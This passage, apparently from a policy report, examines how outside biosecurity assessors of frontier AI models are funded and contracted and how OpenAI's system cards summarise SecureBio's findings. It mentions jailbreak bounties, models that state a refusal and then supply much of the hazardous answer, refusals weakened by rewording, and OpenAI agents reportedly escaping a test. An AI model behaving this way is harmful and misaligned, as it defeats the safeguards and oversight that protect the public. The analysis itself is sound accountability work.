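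Evidence from credit ratings comes closer to this kind of judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. That fits the argument about repeat work, although Strobl and Xia could not assign the agencies at random.

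### Who would run a common fund?

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund so that developers would no longer choose and pay their own assessors. Each leading company would contribute a share of its investment in general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, or between $10 million and $50 million per company by the proposal's 2025 figures. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose one for each job and pay it. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

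The contributions look large enough to cover biology testing. The largest trial so far of AI help in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), so the smallest contribution would pay for five such trials. Because the fund would choose the assessor, a developer could no longer reward a lenient report with more work.

The companies would contribute to the fund voluntarily and could leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, should bring the first members together and provide the initial money. This is probably the quickest way to start, but it leaves the fund dependent on the goodwill of the companies it is supposed to be independent of. If the fund chose assessors its members disliked, they might give less the following year.

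This is why Kalkar and colleagues want a law. They compare the present market with the one for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the rating it wanted from one agency could go to another. In their plan, companies must pay into a pooled fund in advance. A separate administrator assigns assessors, and a company can object to one with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but cannot choose its own. Payment is also compulsory in their precedents, where US public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. They are less keen on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing content. Meta put an initial $130 million for the board into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

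Their plan also includes checks similar to Gujarat's surprise visits. The fund would keep a protected reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto its use. A separate oversight body would inspect a random selection of finished assessments. Koivula and Tlaie mention the need for a second reviewer, but do not include repeat testing in their fund.

Two practical problems would remain under either plan, and the first is time. SecureBio had only eighteen days to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Kalkar and colleagues imagine assessors bidding for each job with a written proposal and a committee weighing the bids, which could easily take longer than the test itself. The fund would probably have to assign assessors to developers for a year or more in advance, which would bring back some of the familiarity that rotation is meant to prevent.

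The other problem is the shortage of assessors. The Gujarat experiment used dozens of audit firms, enough to make random assignments hard to predict. If only two or three organisations can test a model for biological uplift, a developer can predict who will come, and the fund can hardly drop any of them. METR, one of whose staff helped to lead the laboratory trial, considers the shortage of skilled people a greater obstacle to more such trials than money. That trial needed four people full-time for over a year. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for training and for newcomers, which is sensible but slow.

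Most of this is still a proposal, and many of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues describe do not exist yet. The closest law in force is an Illinois one that, from 2028, requires large developers to undergo yearly audits by people who are "financially independent" of frontier companies. It will matter a good deal whether an auditor paid directly by the developer can count as financially independent.

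### The Active Site trial

In one case, developers' money has already reached biology researchers through an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for a $1.9 million laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, also contributed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the science.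 They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, three tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks in the trial, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

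The main result is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says only that the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

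The re-examination by SecureBio and RAND weakens it further. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces of DNA for the assembly task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore be 41% rather than 21%, so poor lab technique may explain fewer of the failures than first appeared.

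None of this points to interference by the funders. Hong and colleagues published the weaknesses of their own trial. They registered their main measure before the trial started and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so nobody could pick a more convenient result afterwards. They say the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over the design or how the trial was run.

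An advisory board of ten outside experts, including one representative each from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the paper and then authorised publication. Hong and colleagues do not give the board's voting rules. Either representative could have blocked the paper if the decision had to be unanimous, but the two could not have done so by themselves if a majority was enough. Anyone who commissions similar work should insist that the paper state the voting rules, which would take only a sentence.

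Readers also have to know where to look, because the competing interests section lists none and the Frontier Model Forum's grant appears in the acknowledgements. The acknowledgements also list staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for help with design and operations, and staff at SecureBio. One SecureBio staff member is listed both for helping with the study and for serving on the committee that ruled on which participants had attended enough to count. This is not improper, and a trial like this one would be hard to run without such people. But it shows how few wholly unconnected experts there are, even when no single developer funds the work.

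The result was also fairly comfortable for the companies behind the Forum, so its publication is weak evidence that the board would publish an unfavorable one. If novices with AI had clearly outperformed the rest, the result would have been more embarrassing for the developers and quite possibly more dangerous to publish in detail. The board might then have had a legitimate safety reason to withhold it, as well as a commercial one.

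## Reading the nondisclosure and publication terms

An assessor may be unable to publish its findings because it promised the developer not to. Few of these promises are public. The fullest text available is in an appendix to OpenAI's November 2025 article on external testing, which quotes three passages from the company's agreements with pre-release assessors.

OpenAI describes the passages as illustrative, and they come from more than one agreement. A publication clause and a confidentiality clause both call the assessor the "Supplier" and probably belong together. A list of exceptions refers instead to a "Researcher" and has different rules. OpenAI does not say who signed which version, and it left out some of the surrounding text. SecureBio or any other biosecurity assessor may have signed either version or negotiated better terms. The passages are a good guide to what OpenAI asks for,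 but they don't show what a particular assessor accepted.

### The publication clause

The publication clause lets the assessor use its work product, roughly whatever it creates or discovers during the job, for research, academic, scientific and educational purposes. It sets three conditions:

- The use must not be commercial.
- It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed to that in writing beforehand.
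- The assessor must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before it publishes or discloses anything.

The condition about written approval matters most. It means the assessor cannot publish until OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI had only a right to review, it could object to a paragraph and the assessor could publish it anyway. OpenAI says elsewhere in the article that it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause, as printed, does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds. It also sets no deadline for a reply, so an assessor that heard nothing back would still be unable to publish. The full agreement may deal with this, and anyone negotiating one should make sure that it does.

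The ban on commercial use is awkward for firms that sell testing. A free technical report probably counts as research, even if it also brings in customers, but a paid briefing to an insurer on a model's risks probably doesn't. The clause doesn't define the boundary, so a cautious assessor would ask first.

The clause also defines OpenAI's confidential information to include its unreleased models, their outputs, and any work product that the assessor created or discovered by using them, so the assessor's own findings are confidential. A model is unreleased if the general public does not have it on the date when the assessor proposes to publish. The restriction can continue after launch because the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model. If OpenAI launches a later checkpoint than the one the assessor tested, the tested one stays unreleased permanently. A helpful-only version,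 which OpenAI never intends to sell, also stays unreleased.

### The confidentiality clause

The confidentiality clause is broader. It covers information about OpenAI's business and technology that the assessor receives or can access, the assessor's work product, and the terms of the agreement. The assessor must keep all of this secret and not use it "in any way" except to do the job.

This clause makes an assessor's work product confidential, whichever model it came from. If an assessor tests the public version of a model as part of a paid job, the scores are confidential, even though any customer could run the same test. On its own, the clause would forbid almost any publication. The publication clause presumably exists to relax that restriction.

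Keeping the terms secret makes an assessor's statement harder to judge. The fee, the scope of the work and the approval right are terms of the agreement. An assessor bound by this clause could not explain that its report is short because OpenAI refused to approve the rest. Without permission, it also could not say who paid. SecureBio promises to disclose its funding in every public report, so it presumably has different terms or gets that permission. OpenAI has published the excerpts, so assessors can now discuss the wording in general, but confirming that their own contract contains the same words might still be a breach.

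The restriction on use could hinder testing even when an assessor has no plans to publish. Suppose an assessor discovers that a certain style of question gets past one company's biological safeguards. Read literally, the clause would bar the assessor from trying the same style on another company's model, because that would be using confidential work product for another purpose. Specialists are unlikely to forget what they know between jobs, and OpenAI may never have enforced the clause this way. But a developer could invoke it against an assessor it had fallen out with.

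Three exceptions let the assessor disclose information that becomes public through no fault of its own, information it can show it already had, and information it receives from someone entitled to pass it on. The first exception allows the assessor to repeat a finding once OpenAI has summarised it in a system card, but not to add a caveat that OpenAI left out, because the caveat is still secret.

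### The exceptions in the researcher agreement

The agreement with a "Researcher" has more ways out.

The duty of secrecy ends two years after each piece of information is disclosed, unless the information is a trade secret, in which case the duty lasts as long as the secret does. In US law a trade secret is, broadly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The design of a safety classifier could easily qualify. A finding that an obsolete checkpoint answered too many virology questions seems a much weaker candidate, but OpenAI could argue that it qualifies, and the assessor would have to decide whether to risk a lawsuit.

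The researcher may also include information in a non-commercial research or academic publication if OpenAI approves it in writing or if it comes from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. The clause excludes, "for the avoidance of doubt", any results or output from a version that was never generally available.

Like the confidentiality clause, the researcher agreement exempts information that is already public, that the researcher already had, or that the researcher lawfully got from someone else. It also exempts information that the researcher's own people developed independently, but only if those people had no access to OpenAI's confidential material. That condition might be easy to meet at a large university, where some colleagues will know nothing of the earlier test, but impossible at a biosecurity nonprofit with one AI team.

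Lastly, the researcher may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must first try to limit the disclosure and to get a protective order or other confidential treatment, and it must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would cover a response to a subpoena, but not an assessor's voluntary warning to a regulator.

None of the three passages mentions biology or danger to the public. They protect a company's information as an agreement about accounting software might. They cover even a harmless percentage unless an exception applies, and if one does, they would not stop an assessor from publishing a dangerous protocol. Restrictions based on biological danger have to come from elsewhere, such as other parts of the contract or the assessor's own rules.

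### One finding followed for two years

An invented case shows how the terms work together. An assessor gets access to a checkpoint of an OpenAI model on 1 March 2027. Four days later, it finds that the model, with all its safeguards on, will explain how to get a hazardous DNA order past a supplier's screening. The assessor tells the company, which retrains the model and launches a later version on 1 April. On 1 June, the assessor tries similar prompts on the public model from an ordinary account, and some of them still work.

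The table gives the most natural reading of each excerpt taken alone. A lawyer with the full agreement might reach a different answer.

| When | Publication clause | Confidentiality clause | Researcher agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | March finding only with written approval | March finding barred | March finding only with written approval |
| After launch | No change, because OpenAI never released that checkpoint | Only what OpenAI itself has made public | No change |
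| After repeating the test | June result needs approval if it is part of the job | June result barred if it is part of the job, and arguable otherwise | June result free in non-commercial research, March finding still restricted |
| After two years | No change | No change | March finding free unless it is a trade secret |

Launching a model makes little difference to what the assessor may publish. If OpenAI had released the same checkpoint that the assessor tested, the March finding would no longer have been the output of an unreleased model, but the assessor would still have needed approval to publish it, because the publication clause covers all of its work product. The tested and released versions often differ anyway.

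Repeating the test helps more, but has a serious limitation. Under the researcher agreement, the assessor can publish its June result without asking anyone, but it cannot add that it found the same weakness on 5 March and told OpenAI before launch. Readers would learn that the model has a flaw, but not that the developer had known about it for almost a month when it launched with an incomplete fix. That undisclosed history is at least as important as the flaw itself to anyone judging whether the developer behaves responsibly.

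Even the June test could breach the confidentiality clause. The assessor ran it independently, so the result may not count as work product. But it chose the prompts because of what it had learned in March, and the clause forbids it to use that knowledge for anything but the job. OpenAI told an outside survey that assessors who test the deployed model independently may publish without approval, which suggests that it would not object. An assessor would be wise to get that in writing, and would also have to check the terms of service for ordinary users.

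The two-year exception comes too late to protect most people from the model in question, because developers replace their models so often that few people would still be using one launched in April 2027 by March 2029. Publication would mostly help historians, or readers checking whether the developer's past assurances were true. The exception also appears only in the researcher agreement, and the Supplier clauses, as printed, have no expiry date.

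### What other developers allow

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their publication terms in a survey and published the answers in late 2025. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains a later round, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each round covered the company's flagship model at the time.

| Developer | Late 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
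| OpenAI | Free to publish independent tests of the released model, with approval needed for pre-release results | Same |
| Anthropic | May publish after company review and possible redaction | Same |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff write up the results internally | Company publishes its own summary and has the final say over it |
| xAI | May publish after company review and possible redaction | No survey response |
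| Z.ai | May publish without approval after release | Commissioned no outside pre-release tests |
| Meta | No information | Names its assessors but gives no publication terms |

These are companies' descriptions of their own practice, so they are weaker evidence than a contract. They also leave out what happens in a dispute. Anthropic's answer, for example, is consistent with either an agreement that only lets it suggest redactions or one that lets it insist on them. The survey let companies tick a box if they had committed in advance to reproduce an outsider's report in the model card without redactions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not tick it in 2026.

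Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most liberal answer in 2025, but the only outside tester it named was an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The academy may not have needed Z.ai's permission to publish, but it was hardly free to say what it liked, because it answered to the ministry.

Google DeepMind's answers are the most restrictive for readers. In 2025 it did not name its outside testers. The testers chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data, but Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. By 2026 it had named three testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It described only one route to publication, a high-level summary in its own model card or technical report. The testers' work may have been excellent, but readers have no separate account to compare with the company's.

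OpenAI gave the most detailed answer. It may print excerpts from an assessor's report, or its own summary, which it shows to the assessor to check the facts. It has "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". That is reasonable on its own, because the card is OpenAI's document, but it causes difficulty when combined with the approval right. An assessor that thinks the card understates its finding can complain to OpenAI before launch. If OpenAI disagrees, the assessor needs OpenAI's approval to explain the disagreement in public.

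OpenAI also told the Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, citing some of the testing by US and UK government institutes as an example. So when there is no public report, it may be because the evaluator preferred not to publish one, not because the developer blocked it.

Similar terms can apply to people who attack a model's safeguards for a prize. OpenAI ran a biological bug bounty for GPT-5.5 from April to June 2026. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on all five test questions. Participants signed a nondisclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their correspondence. Anthropic's bounty pays up to $35,000 and also requires such an agreement, although participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part. Google's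 terms are looser. Researchers who find a fault in its AI products control when they disclose it, but Google expects notice and may withhold the reward if a disclosure endangers users.

### New terms in autumn 2026

Both rounds of the survey took place before OpenAI's serious security incidents in the summer of 2026, in which its own AI agents got out of a test. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessment, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. The principles cover tests of whether safeguards stop uplift in biology. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says developers would get time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, and could request redactions.

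A right to request redactions would be weaker than a right to approve the whole text if the assessor could refuse the request. But these are only principles, and an assessor is bound by the contract it signs. It is also reasonable for a developer to ask for time to fix a problem. Security researchers routinely delay publication so that a company can repair a fault before criminals learn of it, and the case for delay is stronger when the fault involves biological weapons. An open-ended delay, however, would in practice amount to a veto.

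In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with clearer terms. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get internal access that outsiders do not normally have. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, and periods for publication and responsible disclosure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the terms it accepted. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it was unable to assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

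Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

These terms look clearly better for readers than the 2025 excerpts. Under the publication clause, OpenAI could withhold approval for a bad reason and the assessor might not be able to mention it. Apollo can at least tell readers that something is missing and why it matters. OpenAI can still remove evidence, so readers may have to take Apollo's word for a conclusion, but they will know they are doing so.

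Biosecurity assessors may not have the same terms. The pilot covers alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four organisations specialises in biology. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the same weeks, and may have worked under the old terms, Apollo's terms, or different ones.

The pilot also appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot and OpenAI's choice of partners.

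Anthropic made a similar change in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that evaluators should see evidence that Anthropic can't publish and report reasoned conclusions. The update also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but it explicitly promises publication only for METR, so readers would need to ask whether the promise covers the biological work.

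### Whether the law lets a contractor speak

An assessor that cannot get approval might still want to warn somebody, and several laws protect people who report wrongdoing despite a confidentiality agreement. Most cover reports to the authorities but not public statements, and they tend to protect individuals more clearly than organisations.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the law aimed most directly at this problem. According to the text on FindLaw, it forbids developers of the most powerful models from making contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The dangers include a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage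 in a single incident. Expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon is one of the listed causes, so an assessor's worst findings could be among the dangers the law covers.

However, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers contractors, and that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. LawAI considers this an important gap because developers often use contractors for safety testing.

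Lawmakers apparently chose to exclude contractors. An earlier version of the bill protected both employees and contractors of large developers, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers removed contractors before the bill passed, so a court would probably be reluctant to interpret the law as covering them.

LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could claim to be effectively an employee. That might help an individual scientist who has spent a year working in a developer's offices, but not a nonprofit hired for eighteen days. A lawyer might also argue that an assessor's own staff are covered employees, because they are someone's employees and the definition refers to people responsible for assessing risk. LawAI does not read the law that way, and relying on such an argument without legal advice would be risky.

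SB 53 may still help contractors indirectly. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a system card misrepresents what an assessor found, the developer may be breaking the law, which matters under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives individuals immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Unlike the protections in SB 53, the immunity is open to contractors. But a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and then the immunity would not apply. It also covers only trade secret law, so a developer could still try to sue for breach of contract, or stop hiring the assessor. The Act expects companies to mention the immunity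 in confidentiality agreements with their individual contractors and consultants, and a company that leaves it out can lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from them. An individual expert should look for that notice before signing.

Securities law also protects a narrow set of disclosures. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the Commission about a possible securities violation. The rule is not limited to employees, so it could protect a scientist who believed that a developer had misled investors about how dangerous its model was. It would not protect the same scientist for writing to a newspaper, or for reporting a biological risk that had nothing to do with investors.

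Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract when enforcing it would harm the public. An assessor that relied on this would find out whether a court agreed only after the developer had sued.

The European Union's rules offer the strongest protection. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers as well as employees. It also protects organisations connected with the person who reports, and it counts early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. People are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach, and they cannot sign these rights away.

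The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, or if there is good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. A biological finding could meet the second condition. The report must still be about a breach of EU law, such as a developer's failure to assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and it is unclear how much it would help an American assessor that tested an American company's model in America.

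Developers' own policies sometimes go further than US law. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said that their whistleblowing policies protect contractors, and suppliers with access to company systems, from retaliation. OpenAI's policy also protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. But a company can change its own policy, and protection from retaliation is not permission to publish. Anthropic and Meta also said that their policies explicitly cover misleading statements about AI capabilities to the public, regulators or evaluators. OpenAI did not select that option, the one that would best fit an assessor who thinks a system card has misdescribed its work.

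## Comparing the developer's summary with the assessor's own report

Readers can find some of what a developer removed from an assessor's account by comparing the developer's summary with the assessor's own report line by line. A contract shows only what the developer could remove. The comparison takes more patience than technical knowledge. It works only when the assessor has published something, and it can't reveal a finding that both parties left out.

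GPT-5.5 is a good model for practising this comparison. SecureBio tested it from 2 to 9 April 2026 and published a long report while the OpenAI Foundation's grant was still undecided. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, covers the same work in five paragraphs.

### Matching the versions

The two documents' findings can be compared because both describe the same model under the same conditions. OpenAI gave SecureBio two pre-release checkpoints and switched off the outer filters that normally block hazardous biology. SecureBio ran its question sets on the newer checkpoint, and its experts questioned both by hand. OpenAI says in the card that the released model differed slightly from the ones SecureBio tested.

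A reader can catch misstatements by tracing each sentence of the developer's summary back to the assessor's report, and omissions by checking whether each finding in the report appears in the summary.

### What OpenAI kept

OpenAI's passage follows SecureBio's opening summary closely, often word for word, and nothing in it is plainly false. It repeats SecureBio's finding that GPT-5.5 was at or near the top on expert-level biology questions and beat all the human experts. It also includes the less conclusive results on longer tasks, and the caution that the model refused too many of the protein-design tasks for SecureBio to judge its ability well.

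OpenAI also printed in full the conclusion it had most reason to cut. SecureBio had not systematically tested whether users could get around the model's refusals. Given that uncertainty and the model's strong reasoning, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help expert attackers with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

One of OpenAI's changes makes the text more accurate. SecureBio's opening summary describes fairly robust refusals on both conceptual and practical questions, but its report later explains that the model would discuss concepts and tended to withhold practical details. OpenAI's summary describes a boundary between the conceptual and the practical, which is closer to what SecureBio's experts saw.

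Reading in this direction also reveals a small error in both summaries. On World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about very rare specialist knowledge, one human expert did better than the model. That person had answered only two questions, so the exception hardly matters, but a careful reader still has to read beyond SecureBio's opening summary.

### What the card left out

Reading in the other direction turns up more.

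| Finding in SecureBio's report | In SecureBio's opening summary? | In OpenAI's card? |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually refused detailed help with high-risk requests | Yes | Yes |
| SecureBio did not systematically test attempts to bypass refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Help with expert planning remains a critical concern | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording a request could weaken refusals | Yes | No |
| The model sometimes refused a task and then supplied much of the answer | No | No |
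| The pattern of refusals probably limits help to novices | No | No |
| Scores on each question set | No | No |
| Three experts spent about 22 hours questioning the model | No | No |

The missing scores are the easiest to recover. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and refused none of the 322 questions. It scored 56.2% on molecular biology, 64.7% on human pathogens and 53.2% on World-Class Bio. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI charts its own run of SecureBio's virology questions but lists 350 of them, so readers can't assume it used the same set.

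OpenAI repeats the experts' conclusions about refusals, so it matters how long they spent testing, which a reader can't tell from the card alone. The three experts have PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. They spent an average of about seven hours each on two checkpoints, which is enough to notice a pattern but not to show that a refusal holds up against someone determined to get around it.

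SecureBio's short, general sentence about rewording comes directly after its sentence about the model recognising high-risk prompts and refusing detailed help. OpenAI kept the earlier sentence, dropped the qualification and went on to the model's scientific reasoning. Readers of the card learn that SecureBio had not tested this kind of weakness systematically, but not that it had found some evidence of it without trying very hard.

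The answers GPT-5.5 gave after refusing are more serious. In some runs, it declined a task, offered a safer-sounding alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task required. SecureBio saw this in two sets of long tasks and in its experts' conversations with the model. On a task about evading DNA-synthesis screening, the model wholly or partly refused 23% of the time, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On one planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks.

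SecureBio describes the problem clearly in the body of its report and notes that it occurred in all three places. But the opening summary, which is the part most people read, mentions only safer and less hazardous responses. The SecureBio employee who negotiated the OpenAI Foundation's grant later called the problem the biggest concern in the assessment and described the safeguards on those tests as illusory. His description fits the model's own refusals but can't cover the outer filters, because OpenAI had switched them off.

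An attentive reader might have noticed a gap in OpenAI's card even without SecureBio's report. The card reproduces SecureBio's conclusion, which relies partly on the model's "blind spots on dual-use topics", but never describes a blind spot. When a summary omits evidence that a conclusion depends on, it is worth asking the assessor what that evidence was.

### How a score can hide an answered refusal

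The usual statistics would not have revealed this problem. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and begins eight attempts with a refusal. A refusal rate of 80% looks fairly safe. Assessors often also report a refusal-corrected score, which measures accuracy only on the attempts that the model did not refuse. Here that score would leave out all eight refusals, including any that the model followed with an answer.

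Comparing the refusal rate with the uncorrected score reveals when refusals came with useful answers. Suppose a model refuses eight of ten attempts. If those refusals gave nothing away, it could score at most 20% across all ten, so a score of 50% would show that some of them included useful answers. SecureBio found this kind of mismatch in GPT-5.5's results on several protein-design tasks, and the explanation was in the transcripts.

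Refusal-corrected scores are useful for estimating what a model knows. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports SecureBio's question-set results in this form and explains what the correction means. But a reader who wants to know whether refusals work also needs the uncorrected score or an account from someone who has read the transcripts.

### Pressure and other explanations

OpenAI had the final say over its card, and the public version of its publication clause requires assessors to get its approval before publishing. OpenAI could have used this control to remove bad news, but several more ordinary explanations fit at least part of the evidence.

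OpenAI's five-paragraph summary can't include everything in SecureBio's report, and the experts' hours are an obvious thing to cut. But lack of space is a poor explanation for omitting the nine-word sentence about rewording, since OpenAI uses 17 words in the same passage to repeat the previous sentence's point that SecureBio worked without the biological filters.

Shared drafting better explains why OpenAI's passage does not mention answers given after refusals. One sentence in the passage still begins "Overall, we found", where "we" means SecureBio. Whoever prepared the passage apparently worked from SecureBio's opening summary, or a draft of it, and would have found no mention of the problem there. SecureBio is therefore partly responsible for what the card's readers missed.

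The sentence about rewording is in SecureBio's published summary, so copying from that version can't explain why it is missing from OpenAI's summary. SecureBio might have added the sentence after OpenAI copied the text. OpenAI also says it shows assessors its summaries to check the facts, so SecureBio may have read the passage and been content with it, or asked for a change that OpenAI didn't make.

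The disabled filters could also have influenced the decision. The released product's filters might catch some of what the model let through, so OpenAI could reasonably worry that the weaknesses would give a misleading picture. SecureBio was careful about this too. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 on its refusal test, but the GPT-5.4 result included filters, and SecureBio drew no conclusion about the released product. However, OpenAI chose to describe how the model behaved without filters and reported that it consistently refused detailed help, so that description should include the exceptions.

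Fear of helping attackers seems unlikely to be the reason. SecureBio had described both weaknesses in terms general enough to publish, and OpenAI could have used the same words.

OpenAI may have edited the summary in its own interest, but some of the evidence suggests otherwise. It printed SecureBio's harshest conclusion and left out a finding in its own favour, that the pattern of refusals probably limits how much help novices get. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that someone cut the exceptions for brevity because they did not think them important. Either way, a person who read only the card would think the refusals more reliable than SecureBio had found them.

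### The promised rerun

OpenAI wrote in the card that SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the released model and report any differences "as needed". That wording makes it hard to check whether SecureBio followed through. If SecureBio reported nothing, it might have found no differences worth mentioning or never done the rerun.

The next assessment, of GPT-5.6 Sol, would have been a natural place to mention a rerun of GPT-5.5, but neither SecureBio's public summary nor OpenAI's account refers to one. Yet GPT-5.5's score on World-Class Bio had changed. In April, SecureBio reported 53.2% for GPT-5.5. In its later summary, it gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5, which puts the older model at about 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the exact figures as 68.3% and 59.7%.

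Several things could have raised the score by 6.5 points:

- **Chance.** This is very unlikely, because SecureBio ran the test repeatedly and gave a margin of only 0.6 points either way in April.
- **Refusals.** GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the questions. If SecureBio counted those as wrong in April and excluded them later, the score would rise only to about 56%.
- **The software around the model.** SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which could have helped it. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% without Codex too, so the tool probably didn't add six points to GPT-5.5.
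- **A change in the test.** The questions have written answers, which SecureBio grades against lists of things that an answer must and must not contain. A revised list, a different grader or a new selection of questions could easily move the average.
- **A different version of GPT-5.5.** SecureBio may have tested the released model, as OpenAI had said it would.

The last two seem the most plausible, but neither organisation explains the change where it gives the new figure. SecureBio refers readers to a longer technical report for its full scores and methods, and that is the first place to look for an answer. It also promises to publish corrections when it finds errors, but a change of method isn't an error, so a short note beside the new figure would be more useful.

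The size of the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which source is used for GPT-5.5's score. Comparing GPT-5.5's score in SecureBio's April report with GPT-5.6 Sol's in OpenAI's July card gives an increase of 15 points in under three months. Using the July card for both gives an increase of less than nine. A headline could therefore report the larger, much more alarming increase using two genuine scores.

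Smaller changes of this kind are common. OpenAI's September card gives GPT-5.6 Sol 67.6% on World-Class Bio and 66.5% on the human pathogen questions, down from 68.3% and 68.4% in July. In July, OpenAI reported the best score from any version SecureBio tested, so the choice of version may explain the difference. Comparisons between two models are safest when the figures come from a single document that treats both models in the same way.

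### The same check on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026 and published the card for its general release on 9 July. Comparing the card with SecureBio's summary reflects better on OpenAI this time.

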